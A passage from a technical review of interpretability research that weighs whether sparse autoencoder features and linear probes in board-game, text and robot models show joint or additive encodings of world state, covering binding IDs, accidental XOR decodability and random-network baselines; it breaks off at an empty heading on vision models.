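The gap in Othello is probably smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues, who used the same evaluation code, point out that it divides the Othello total by 192 facts although only 128 count, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. They kept this scale to make their scores comparable with those of Karvonen and colleagues. If the published 0.52 is on the same scale, the true average is 0.78. The random network's score of 0.27 supports this. The player's own discs occupy about 17 of the 64 squares on average, so a feature that is always active would have an F1 score of about 0.42 for a typical square. A score of 0.27 would be oddly low, but the corrected value of 0.41 is about what we would expect.

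### Features for tactics and threats

Karvonen and colleagues also tested chess properties that depend on several squares by definition. The table shows F1 scores for a selection.

| Property | Linear probe | Best single feature | Best single feature, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| *En passant* capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Opponent threatens a given square | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
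| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

*En passant* is the most convincing case. This capture is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn advances two squares and lands beside one of the player's own pawns. One feature detects this well, and no feature from the random network is comparable. The perfect score for check is less impressive, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign that the model could copy. The best feature for "can give check" is hardly better than one from the random network.

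Karvonen and colleagues also found a feature that seems to respond when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces are. They found it by inspecting the positions that most strongly activated features.

But this doesn't show that the model stores the feature. An autoencoder feature, like a neuron, can itself compute an AND of facts that the activation contains only separately. Whether training produces such features depends on the penalty.

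### What the sparsity penalty rewards

Suppose a model stores two facts, A and B, separately. Its activation is $x = a\,u + b\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The coefficient $a$ is 1 when A holds and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is defined the same way for B. Each fact holds in half of all positions, independently of the other. A dictionary containing $u$ and $v$ reconstructs every activation perfectly. When both facts hold, both features have activity 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$.

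A feature that points diagonally, along $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, can rebuild the same activation alone. It needs an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. An autoencoder with three features can take advantage of this:

$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad f_3 = \sqrt{2}\;\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

With three features, the autoencoder can represent "A and not B", "B and not A" and "A and B" separately. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the average penalty falls from $\lambda$ to $(1 + 1 + \sqrt{2})\lambda/4 = 0.85\lambda$. With four features, the autoencoder can lower the penalty further by setting the constant $c$ to the midpoint of the four possible activations and using one feature for each combination of A and B, with an activity of $1/\sqrt{2}$.

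| Dictionary | Features | Average penalty | Coverage of A and B | Reconstruction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | 2 | 1.00λ | 1 | 1 |
| A only; B only; both | 3 | 0.85λ | 0.67 | 1 |
| One for each combination | 4 | 0.71λ | 0.67 | 1 |

The model in this example is completely additive, but the dictionary with the lowest training loss looks like a joint code. That dictionary also has low coverage and high reconstruction, the same pattern that Karvonen and colleagues found, so the gap between their two scores is not evidence that the models store combinations. The comparison with a random network isn't evidence of this either, because a random network's activations contain little information about the board for an autoencoder to split up.

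Correlations between facts strengthen the incentive to combine them into one feature. If five facts always occur together, the sparsity penalty is $5\lambda$ for separate features but only $\sqrt{5}\lambda$, or about $2.24\lambda$, for a single feature. Huben's feature for five white discs in a row may therefore reflect how often such runs occur on Othello boards rather than how the model stores them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot separate them without further assumptions.

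The blog post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* shows this effect in real training runs. Every input had one feature from each of two pairs, such as one colour and one shape, and a small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions. The autoencoders mostly learned combinations. Critics replied that the data contain no trace of the original features, so the combinations describe the data just as well. One of the post's writers largely agreed for the version where both features always had the same strength. The objection does not apply to the example above, because A and B each occur alone in a quarter of all positions.

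The penalty doesn't always favour combinations. The essay *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives a counterexample with two sets of features. If three features in each set are active, a dictionary that represents them separately has 3 + 3 = 6 active features, while one with a feature for every pair across the sets has 3 × 3 = 9. Likewise, a dictionary with a feature for every pair of discs in Othello would incur a very large penalty, because a board with 34 discs would activate 561 of them.

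But an autoencoder can avoid this by dividing the board into blocks. Six squares with three possible contents each have 729 combinations. Ten blocks of six squares and one block of four would need 7,371 features, which fit into a dictionary of 8,192, and only 11 would be active at a time. A dictionary of single squares needs 64 active features if it has features for empty squares. The autoencoders that Cao and colleagues compared had about 220 active features on average. This is far more than the sparsest encoding of the board would need, perhaps because the activations contain much besides the board or because training did not find that encoding.

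The essay mainly argues that an autoencoder trained on one layer cannot reveal whether the model uses separate or combined features. The model's features need not be the sparsest ones, for example if combined features are more convenient for later layers. The autoencoder can therefore combine features that the model keeps separate, or split features that the model combines. Some participants thought this mattered little, since knowing that a model represents "red" and "square" is useful even if the dictionary only has a feature for "red square".

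### Newer dictionaries

Some improvements to sparse autoencoders strengthen the incentive to merge features. Karvonen and colleagues introduced *p-annealing*, which replaces the penalty on $f_i$ with one on $f_i^p$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, so that the penalty comes closer to counting active features. In the example with A and B, replacing two active features with one diagonal feature lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41 when $p = 1$, and to 1.07 when $p = 0.2$. Coverage still improved with p-annealing. The method also reduces the ordinary penalty's tendency to make features too weak, and this benefit may have outweighed the stronger incentive to merge.

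Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tackle the problem directly. They call the merging of independent features *composition*. A related problem is *absorption*, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. A Matryoshka autoencoder has nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls, and the first $m$ features must rebuild the activation without the rest, for several values of $m$:

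$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\| x - c - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \Big\|^2$$

They combine this with a separate limit on how many features are active. In the earlier example, suppose the smallest dictionary has two features, one for A and one for B. If a third feature replaced them whenever both facts hold, the smallest dictionary would have no active features and would rebuild nothing. Its error would then be large, so the features for A and B remain active.

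This worked on artificial data with known general and specific features, while a standard autoencoder showed absorption. However, *HiPACE* (2026) notes that one theoretical argument for the method needs an extra assumption to ensure that the first feature lines up with the general one. On the text model Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the feature directions to see how much they have in common. It explained 55% of the directions' variance for a standard dictionary and 42% for the Matryoshka dictionary, so the Matryoshka features shared less but still had many common parts.

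Bussmann and colleagues also tested the method on the chess model, using the scores of Karvonen and colleagues. With up to 150 active features, coverage and reconstruction were about the same as for other autoencoders, and with more they were slightly worse. If the sparsity penalty had artificially merged many single-square features, and nested training had separated them again, coverage should have risen. It didn't, which is weak evidence that some combinations come from the model. Nested training may also have worked poorly here, for example because the smallest dictionary had too few features for 768 combinations of piece and square. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the model's small activations may have caused the poorer results with many active features.

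The choice of autoencoder can greatly affect the results. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on the original Othello-GPT, all with 8,192 features and between 184 and 260 active at a time. On the same activations, the F1 score for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. None of the designs used nested dictionaries.

An autoencoder based on matching pursuit might suit board games better. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes this design, which selects features one at a time, each time fitting what the earlier ones left unexplained. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), it recovered the structure of artificial data in which features at the same level were correlated, while Matryoshka autoencoders could not fully reconstruct the data. Neighbouring squares are correlated in this way, but neither paper seems to have tested a board model.

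*C²R* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that makes features more consistent across samples, and reports less composition than Matryoshka autoencoders on text models. It measures composition by how similar each feature's direction is to its nearest neighbour. This measure would detect composition in the three-feature dictionary for A and B, because the diagonal lies at 45 degrees to the other two directions. It would miss it in the four-feature dictionary, where every feature is a combination, because those directions are all perpendicular or opposite to each other.

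Researchers have also started to choose autoencoders by their scores on board facts. *Playing Dumb* (2026) used 29 properties of the position and 64 piece locations to select dictionaries with 16,384 features for Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the chess moves of human players at different skill levels. This is sensible if the aim is to find features for known chess concepts and steer the model with them. But such a dictionary isn't independent evidence that the model stores those concepts as separate features, because the selection favoured dictionaries that contain them.

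## Models trained on text, and the state of physical scenes

A board game has a fixed list of squares, so a model can use a separate direction for each fact, such as "D4 is mine". Ordinary text has no fixed list of objects, colours or relations, and each sentence may introduce new ones. To represent "the red box is left of the blue cup", a model has to record which colour goes with which object and which object is on the left. Researchers call this the *binding problem*.

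### Why directions for words are not enough

Adding up one direction for each word cannot solve the binding problem. "The red box is left of the blue cup" and "the blue box is left of the red cup" would give the same sum, as with the squares and discs in Othello. The model could add a direction for each pair, such as "red box", but 1,000 objects and 100 adjectives would need 100,000 pair directions, compared with 1,100 directions for the words. In text, then, even the colour of one object is a combination of two things, the object and the adjective.

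A model could more simply record the order of the words. Let $O = +1$ if "box" comes before "cup" and $-1$ otherwise, and let $C = +1$ if "red" comes before "blue" and $-1$ otherwise. The box is red exactly when $O \cdot C = +1$. An activation with one direction for $O$ and another for $C$ therefore determines the colour of the box, but a linear probe can't read the colour reliably, for the same reason that linear probes failed on black and white discs in Othello.

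Most experiments on text models test how a model links one object to one property. Few test whether it also has features that each represent several such facts together, as a feature for a pattern of discs would.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether word directions carry binding information in three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Their sentences describe pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and vary who acts on whom, who is mentioned first and the grammatical construction. They used an existing method that assigns a direction to every word in the vocabulary, and split the activation at the end of each sentence into a part built from the 16 most active word directions and a remainder. A linear probe on the whole activation identified who acted on whom about 98% of the time. Its accuracy was 57% to 59% on the word part alone, slightly lower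 than on a random subspace of the same size.

The 98% result shows that one token can contain a combination of features. The doctor comes first in "the doctor treated the nurse" and last in "the nurse was treated by the doctor", but acts in both. Who acts therefore depends on the product of word order and voice (active or passive), and a linear probe could not read it reliably if the token contained only the sum of the two.

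It is less clear what the probe's direction represents. Probes trained on other pairs were right only 28% of the time on a new pair, where guessing would give 50%. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing setup. A likely difficulty is that nothing at the end of a sentence marks which of the two people the label refers to, so a probe for "the doctor acts" has no obvious counterpart for a driver and a passenger. At the token for the person in question, where the label means the same thing for every pair, accuracy on new pairs was 59% to 64%. Pushing activations along fitted role directions affected the binding no more than control pushes did. But a separate check of the editing method also failed, so this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use those directions.

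### Matching tags on separate tokens

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model attaches one tag to "Alice" and "France" and another to "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Alice, it looks for the country whose tag matches hers. They call these tags *binding IDs*. For the $k$-th pair, with name $e$ and country $a$, the proposed activations are

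$$x_{\text{name}} = f(e) + b(k), \qquad x_{\text{country}} = g(a) + b'(k)$$

To test this in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the activations for the second and first countries. They added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. The model then swapped the answers, and its accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the names' tags, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

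The same average difference worked for many names and countries, so word and tag combine additively within each token. Tags also carry over between tasks. With three people and countries, the model was right 88% of the time with tags estimated from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 30% with no tags. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model uses a different mechanism.

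The fact that Alice lives in France is thus spread over at least two tokens. A probe at "France" could find the country and its tag, but the tag doesn't identify Alice. Even a linear probe that read every token at once could not reliably determine who lives where, because whether two tags match depends on a product, as with $O \cdot C$ above. Attention can compute such products, and Feng and Steinhardt suspect that some attention heads compare the tags.

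Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) present a method for reading facts from a language model's activations in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), separate probes first find the names and countries in a text, and the method then pairs those whose activations match in a "binding subspace". Because it compares activations at two tokens, the method can read facts that a linear probe at either token would miss.

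Feng and colleagues trained these probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They still recovered the correct facts when a prompt injection, a backdoor or gender bias led the model to contradict the text. The method assumes a fixed list of possible properties and reads one pair at a time, so it does not test for features that cover several facts.

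### State assembled when a question needs it

An early study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), could probe objects almost as if they were squares on a game board. To find what a beaker contained after a series of instructions, the researchers averaged the activations of the eight tokens that described its initial contents and trained a probe on the average. Linear probes recovered the current properties and relations of objects. The models, BART and T5, have encoders that read a text in both directions, so later instructions can change the activations of earlier words. This cannot happen in most current language models, because they read only from left to right.

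A left-to-right model can instead store information where it appears and fetch it later. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in three models, including Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. At the token "beer", the model collects tags for the first character, the first container and the first drink. When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, their tags reach the last token, and attention uses them to find "beer", retrieving first the drink's tag and then the drink itself.

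To check the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from one story into another. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model named whichever drink in the current story had the same place in the order as the other story's answer. When they copied it at layers after 56, the model gave the other story's answer. A probe at this token would therefore find the answer's position in the middle layers and the drink itself only in later ones.

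The token "beer" contains information about the character and the container, but it is unclear whether it encodes them separately or jointly. In the story template, the first character always uses the first container and the second character the second, so only two of the four combinations occur. Prakash and colleagues also swapped the tags for character and container together, which has the same effect under either encoding. Stories in which one character fills both containers would help distinguish the two encodings.

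Position tags become unreliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that with 20 groups of words, position accounted for only about 20% of a model's behaviour in the middle of the list. They identified two other mechanisms, one that looks up the word in the question and one that points directly to the answer.

Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In another text, Ann is listed second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. If we copy the last token's activation from the second text into the first, the model outputs "jam" if it uses position, "ale" if it looks up Ann, and "pie" if it uses a pointer to the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed all three mechanisms across nine models, and a simulation that combined them closely predicted the models' answers.

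Looking up Ann requires information about her at the token "ale". A linear probe at that token could then read both words, and "Ann loves ale" would be an AND of two readable features rather than an exclusive or. So what a probe can read at one token may depend on the pair's position in the list. These experiments also cover only the retrieval of single facts.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model records a whole scene at one token. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being put in, removed or moved, and end with a query such as "Box 1 contains the". At the query's final token in CodeLlama-13B, linear probes that predicted which box held each mentioned object stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%). Probes that predicted whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly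 90% (chance is about 50%).

Tang and colleagues also failed to find updated box contents at the tokens that describe each change. They conclude that the model doesn't keep a running record of all the boxes but assembles the answer once the question specifies a box. All these probes were linear, so they don't rule out a record that only a nonlinear probe could read. But the contrast with Othello-GPT makes sense, since Othello-GPT needs much of the board for every move. The box texts name all the objects, and the model needs the contents of a box only when a question asks for them.

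When an object is removed from a box, probes can read the combination of object and box, but the model uses something simpler. Tang and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 700 box-object pairs to tell whether the object was in the box, had been removed from it or had never been there. The probes could read removals at both the object's token and the box number. Erasing this information at the object's token made the model treat the object as still in the box, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model evidently uses a tag that marks the object as removed without specifying which box it was removed from.

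As expected, such a tag causes errors when the box matters. The table shows how often the models wrongly left an object out of their answer.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in box 3; remove the hat from box 0; what is in box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill; remove the pill from box 0; what is in box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from box 1; put the peach in box 0; what is in box 0? | 62% | 1% |

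The larger model makes fewer of these errors, especially in the last case. Erasing the tag at one layer corrected 59% to 74% of the errors in the first two cases, which supports the explanation.

### Tracking a whole arrangement

A task in which every step rearranges several objects gives a model more reason to combine them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained or fine-tuned language models to report the order of a few objects after each of a series of reshufflings. They did not find models that applied the reshufflings one by one. Instead, the models combined neighbouring reshufflings into longer ones, roughly doubling the length at each layer:

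$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the reshuffling at step $t$, and $h_{t,l}$ is what the model has computed by layer $l$ at that step's token. The current arrangement ends up at a single token, but a probe in an early layer would find it only for the first few steps. Later tokens at that layer contain the combined effect of recent reshufflings, not yet an arrangement.

The probes test for the whole arrangement and for its *parity*, which is even or odd depending on how many swaps of two objects it takes to produce it. Reading the whole arrangement with a linear probe does not show that the encoding is joint, because an additive encoding of each object's place would be enough. With five objects, the probe could score each of the 120 arrangements by counting how many objects it has in the right place. The correct arrangement would score 5 and every other at most 3. The additive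 encoding needs only 16 dimensions, while a joint encoding needs 119.

Parity is more informative because the positions of up to three of the five objects give no information about it. If we know where three objects are, the other two can still be in either order, and one order is even and the other odd. A linear fit to an additive encoding of single objects therefore explains none of the variance in parity. A linear probe that reads parity accurately must be using a feature that depends on at least four objects at once.

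Li, Guo and Andreas found that some models compute parity early and use it to rule out half the arrangements. This is good evidence for a combined feature in a language model. When a model has this feature, a linear parity probe should become accurate after a fixed number of layers, but Li, Guo and Andreas also describe a model in which linear probes could not detect parity. Parity is an unusual combination because it is easy to compute from the input, by adding up the parities of the reshufflings and checking whether the sum is even, so the result doesn't show that models form features for other groups of objects. The parity probes also don't test the places of single objects, so they don't show whether the models have an additive encoding as well.

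### Positions in physical scenes

"The box is left of the cup" is a fact about two objects, but reading it doesn't require a joint feature. If $x_{\text{box}}$ and $x_{\text{cup}}$ are horizontal positions, the box is on the left when $x_{\text{cup}} - x_{\text{box}}$ is positive, and a linear probe can compute this difference from an additive encoding. Distance is different, because

$$(x_{\text{box}} - x_{\text{cup}})^2 = x_{\text{box}}^2 + x_{\text{cup}}^2 - 2\,x_{\text{box}}\,x_{\text{cup}}$$

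contains a product of the two positions. Probes for distance or contact could therefore reveal interactions that probes for "left of" cannot.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for six relations, such as "above" and "behind", in sentences like "The cup is above the table." Linear probes were almost perfect at all three layers tested, and nonlinear probes did no better. But the sentences name the relation, so the probes may only be detecting that word. Detecting the word would not count as having a world model under the definition Li and colleagues propose. They raise a similar concern about linear maps of geography found in language models, because statistics of which words occur together already contain rough maps.

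Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether two relations combine additively, which bears more directly on joint features. They added the average activations for "above" and "right" and compared the sum with the average activation for "diagonally above and to the right". In a plane chosen to capture the basic relations, the cosine similarity was 0.99, both for this example and on average across four diagonal relations. In the full activation space, the average similarity was 0.40.

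The sum therefore points the right way within the plane, but its direction accounts for only about 16% of the squared length of the diagonal relation's vector ($0.40^2 = 0.16$). The rest could include a feature specific to the combination or reflect differences in the sentences' wording. Tehenan and colleagues don't distinguish between these possibilities, so the 0.99 is weak evidence against a joint feature. They also don't test whether the encoding of one object's position depends on where another object is.

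The interventions added a relation's direction to the last token and then asked the model where the object was. This worked in all 100 cases for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5 of 100 for "behind". Because the edit came immediately before the answer, it could have made the corresponding word more likely without changing any representation of the scene.

Robot models receive images, so their input does not state spatial relations in words. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters that controls a robot arm from images and written instructions. Their probes predicted how the model's input embedding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps, rather than the position or velocity of any object. The best probes explained between 9% and 67% of the variance, with higher scores for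 longer intervals. They did better on the model's internal activations than on the embedding itself.

Linear probes scored higher than nonlinear ones in 42 of 48 comparisons, 13 of them significantly at the 95% level. Nonlinear probes were never significantly better, so there was no sign of the advantage they had in Othello with black and white labels. However, Molinari and colleagues acknowledge that having data from only 400 episodes may have put the nonlinear probes at a disadvantage. They also did not test for joint features.

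Both activations and embeddings were averaged over all parts of the image before probing. This discards much of the information about which object is where, so the results cannot show whether the model encodes objects separately or in combination.

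## Combinations that can be decoded but may not be used

In a wide nonlinear network, many combinations become decodable by accident, so a linear probe may find one that the network never uses.

### Exclusive ors of unrelated facts

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that if a linear probe can read two features from a language model, it can often read their exclusive or as well, even when the model has no obvious need for it. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) set out to disprove this.

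Marks used statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Half of them began with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". There is no obvious reason for a model to compute the exclusive or of "Alice" and "not", which is true when exactly one of them appears in a statement. Marks took the activation at the final full stop in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. The probes for this exclusive or and several others were right on all or nearly all the test statements.

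If the activations had encoded "not" and the name additively, a linear probe could have read their exclusive or with at most 75% accuracy. Marks also split the statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's average activation from that group's activations. Linear probes could then no longer detect "not" but could still read the exclusive or, so the activations must contain an interaction between the two words. The interaction was faint, and the exclusive or became visible only around the seventh to tenth directions of greatest variation, while "not" lay along the first and the name along the third.

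The training set had only about 2,400 statements for 5,120 dimensions, but this is unlikely to explain the result. Each city appeared in both a statement and its negation with the same name in front, and the two have opposite values of the exclusive or. A probe that memorized cities would have done worse on the test statements.

Replies to the post suggest that the effect is not universal. One reader tested a different model on 100,000 product reviews. Probes detected the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy but reached only 75% on their exclusive or, which a probe can achieve by computing the inclusive or instead. Others found that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

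### A threat to ordinary probes

Marks argued that such combinations should make probes for single features unreliable. Suppose a model stores $A$ along a direction with length $\alpha$ and the product $AB$ along a perpendicular direction with length $\gamma$, where $A$ and $B$ are $\pm 1$. If $B = 1$ throughout the training data, $A$ and $AB$ are always equal, and a probe for $A$ will use both. A maximum-margin probe weights them by their lengths, so its score is proportional to

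$$A\,(\alpha^2 + \gamma^2 B)$$

On new data with $B = -1$, the second term counteracts the first. If the lengths are equal, the terms cancel and the probe's accuracy falls to chance.

Probes often work on new data. A probe that Marks trained to tell true "Alice" statements from false ones also worked well on "Bob" statements. Probes trained on statements without "not" did less well on statements that contained it.

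Shah replied that models probably store ordinary features more strongly than accidental combinations. If $\gamma$ is half of $\alpha$, the score falls from $1.25\alpha^2$ to $0.75\alpha^2$ but keeps the right sign. The effects of several combinations can still add up. Suppose $A$ has a product of this size with each of four features that are constant in the training data. If all four change, the score is $\alpha^2 - 4\gamma^2 = 0$. This would fit the common observation that probes get gradually worse as new data become less like the training data.

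The number of possible combinations is also a problem for the strongest version of Shah's suggestion. If every exclusive or is readable, so are exclusive ors of exclusive ors, and there are about $2^N$ of these for $N$ features. One reader proved that linear probes can read all of them only if the activation has at least about $2^{N/2}$ dimensions, assuming that every combination of the features can occur. With 5,120 dimensions, that allows at most 24 features. Shah expected combinations of many features to be weak or absent, because they are less useful and less likely to arise by accident.

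### How a random layer computes ANDs

One reader suggested that a model may contain combinations it doesn't use because two features can compete for the same attention heads. The model would then write each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Any such regular difference is an interaction, and a probe can amplify it with large weights.

Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer can make ANDs readable without any training. In a layer with random weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, some neurons have weights of the same sign for two inputs $a$ and $b$, and the rest have weights of opposite signs. If only one input is on, both groups have an average output of 0.40. If both are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so the same-sign group averages 0.80 and the opposite-sign group averages 0.33.

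The difference between the two averages is therefore about 0.47 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, apart from random error. Dividing it by 0.47 gives "$a$ and $b$". With 1,000 neurons and no other active inputs, the typical error is about 0.1 when both inputs are on. The exclusive or follows from

$$a \text{ xor } b = a + b - 2\,(a \text{ and } b)$$

The same neurons serve every pair of inputs, as long as only a few inputs are on at once. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain Marks's findings.

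Marks concluded from a control experiment that chance alone does not explain why the combination can be decoded. After Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, the name and "not" were still readable at the final full stop, but the probe for their exclusive or did no better than 75%. Marks leaned towards the idea that the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with the combination.

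However, the proof assumes that the inputs reach the layer clearly. Shuffled attention heads may pass on only a weak trace of earlier words, which would make the interaction weaker still. Another reader tested small random networks and found that exclusive ors were readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature, which in effect gives the network more neurons per feature. Whether a combination becomes readable by accident therefore seems to depend on how many features share the layer and how clearly they reach it.

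### The universal-AND problem

A network solves what Hänni and colleagues call the *universal-AND problem* if the AND of every pair of its inputs can be read from one layer. Newgas (2025) trained small networks to do this in *Compressed Computation*. A typical network had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs.

Every neuron contributed to every output, even when the networks had enough neurons to assign them to particular pairs. Each neuron used only two different weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs $v_1$ and $v_2$, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table shows the output of each class without the noise from other inputs, for neurons that add a constant 0.05 before the ReLU.

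| $v_1$ | $v_2$ | A: weights 0.1, 0.1 | B1: weights 0.1, −0.25 | B2: weights −0.25, 0.1 | C: weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear readout can combine these four columns into any function of the two inputs, including

$$v_1 \text{ and } v_2 = 4A - 4B_1 - 4B_2 + 4C$$

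$$v_1 = 4A + \tfrac{8}{3}B_1 - 4B_2 - \tfrac{8}{3}C$$

$$v_1 \text{ xor } v_2 = \tfrac{20}{3}B_1 + \tfrac{20}{3}B_2 - \tfrac{40}{3}C$$

(Newgas's formula for $v_1$ has $B_1$ and $B_2$ the wrong way round.) A network trained only to compute ANDs thus also makes exclusive ors readable. Newgas found a similar pattern after freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout.

The formulas also help explain why probes for single features often still work. The weight vector for the exclusive or is 2.4 times as long as the one for $v_1$. Researchers usually train probes with regularization, which penalizes large weights, so training favours $v_1$ when a probe could use either readout. Newgas notes that this can reverse under a penalty on the weights' absolute values.

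We can check this on the table by fitting a probe for $v_1$ only to the rows with $v_2 = 0$. The solution with the smallest weights is $4A + 4B_1 - 2B_2 - 2C - 0.2$, which gives 0 and 1 on those two rows. On the rows with $v_2 = 1$, which were left out of the fit, it gives 0.1 and 0.8, so a threshold at one half still works. The margin is narrower if the probe is fitted to individual neurons, because the classes differ in size. The outputs on the new rows are then 0.48 and 1.35.

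Accidental combinations are probably harder to read in Othello-GPT than in this toy model. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, Newgas's networks shifted toward cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs. On an Othello board, every square is in one of three states, so 64 of the 192 possible facts about squares are true at once. The signal for each pair would be mixed with noise from many others.

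### When an untrained network passes the test

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generalize the problem from ANDs to almost any property. They consider $k$ properties of the input and a layer of $d$ random features, none larger than $K$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, a linear readout recovers all the properties with a total squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ if

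$$d \ge \frac{k\,K^2 R^2}{\varepsilon\,\delta}$$

Here $R$ measures how complicated the properties are as functions of the input, relative to the kind of random features used. The proof expresses each property as a weighted average over infinitely many random features. A sample of $d$ features approximates this average with a squared error of at most $K^2R^2/d$. The result applies to both single facts and combinations, although a complicated combination generally has a larger $R$ and needs more features.

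We can't tell from the formula whether real networks are wide enough, so Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation. They drew two numbers at random, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine waves, and fed the results to a small two-layer network. They used a linear probe to try to recover the two numbers from the network's output features. At a width of about 100, the probe could already recover the numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network, just as it could from networks trained to report them.

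They propose three further tests. The first, *reverse predictivity*, turns the probe around and predicts the activation $f$ from the properties $z$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f - Wz - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ give the best linear fit. This is the share of the activation's variance that the properties explain linearly. Suppose an activation consists of two properties and 98 unrelated features, all independent and with equal variance. A probe can read both properties perfectly, but they explain only 2% of the variance.

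Even perfectly represented properties may be unable to reach a score of 1. If $r$ is the number of linearly independent properties and $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the activation's principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by variance), the highest possible score is

$$C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report $R^2_{\text{rev}}/C_r$, the share of this ceiling that the properties reach.

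The second test, *spectral concentration*, asks whether the properties account for the activation's main directions. It takes the first $r$ principal components and averages the share of each one's variance that the properties explain:

$$SC = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} R^2(\text{component } i \text{ from } z)$$

The third test is to train a probe under one condition and apply it under another. In the simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on points near the centre of the range and tested them farther out. These were the results for networks with 1,024 neurons per layer.

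| Measure | Trained with weight decay | Trained without weight decay | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe, $R^2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reverse predictivity | 1.00 | 0.79 | about 0.2 |
| Spectral concentration | 1.00 | close to 1 | 0.71 |
| Transfer to outer points, $R^2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

At this width, reverse predictivity separates the networks most clearly. The other two tests work better on narrower networks, so a high score on either is weak evidence in a very wide one. The two trained networks differ because of weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Reading a property from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so weight decay leads the network to give the property more variance.

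### Results on vision models

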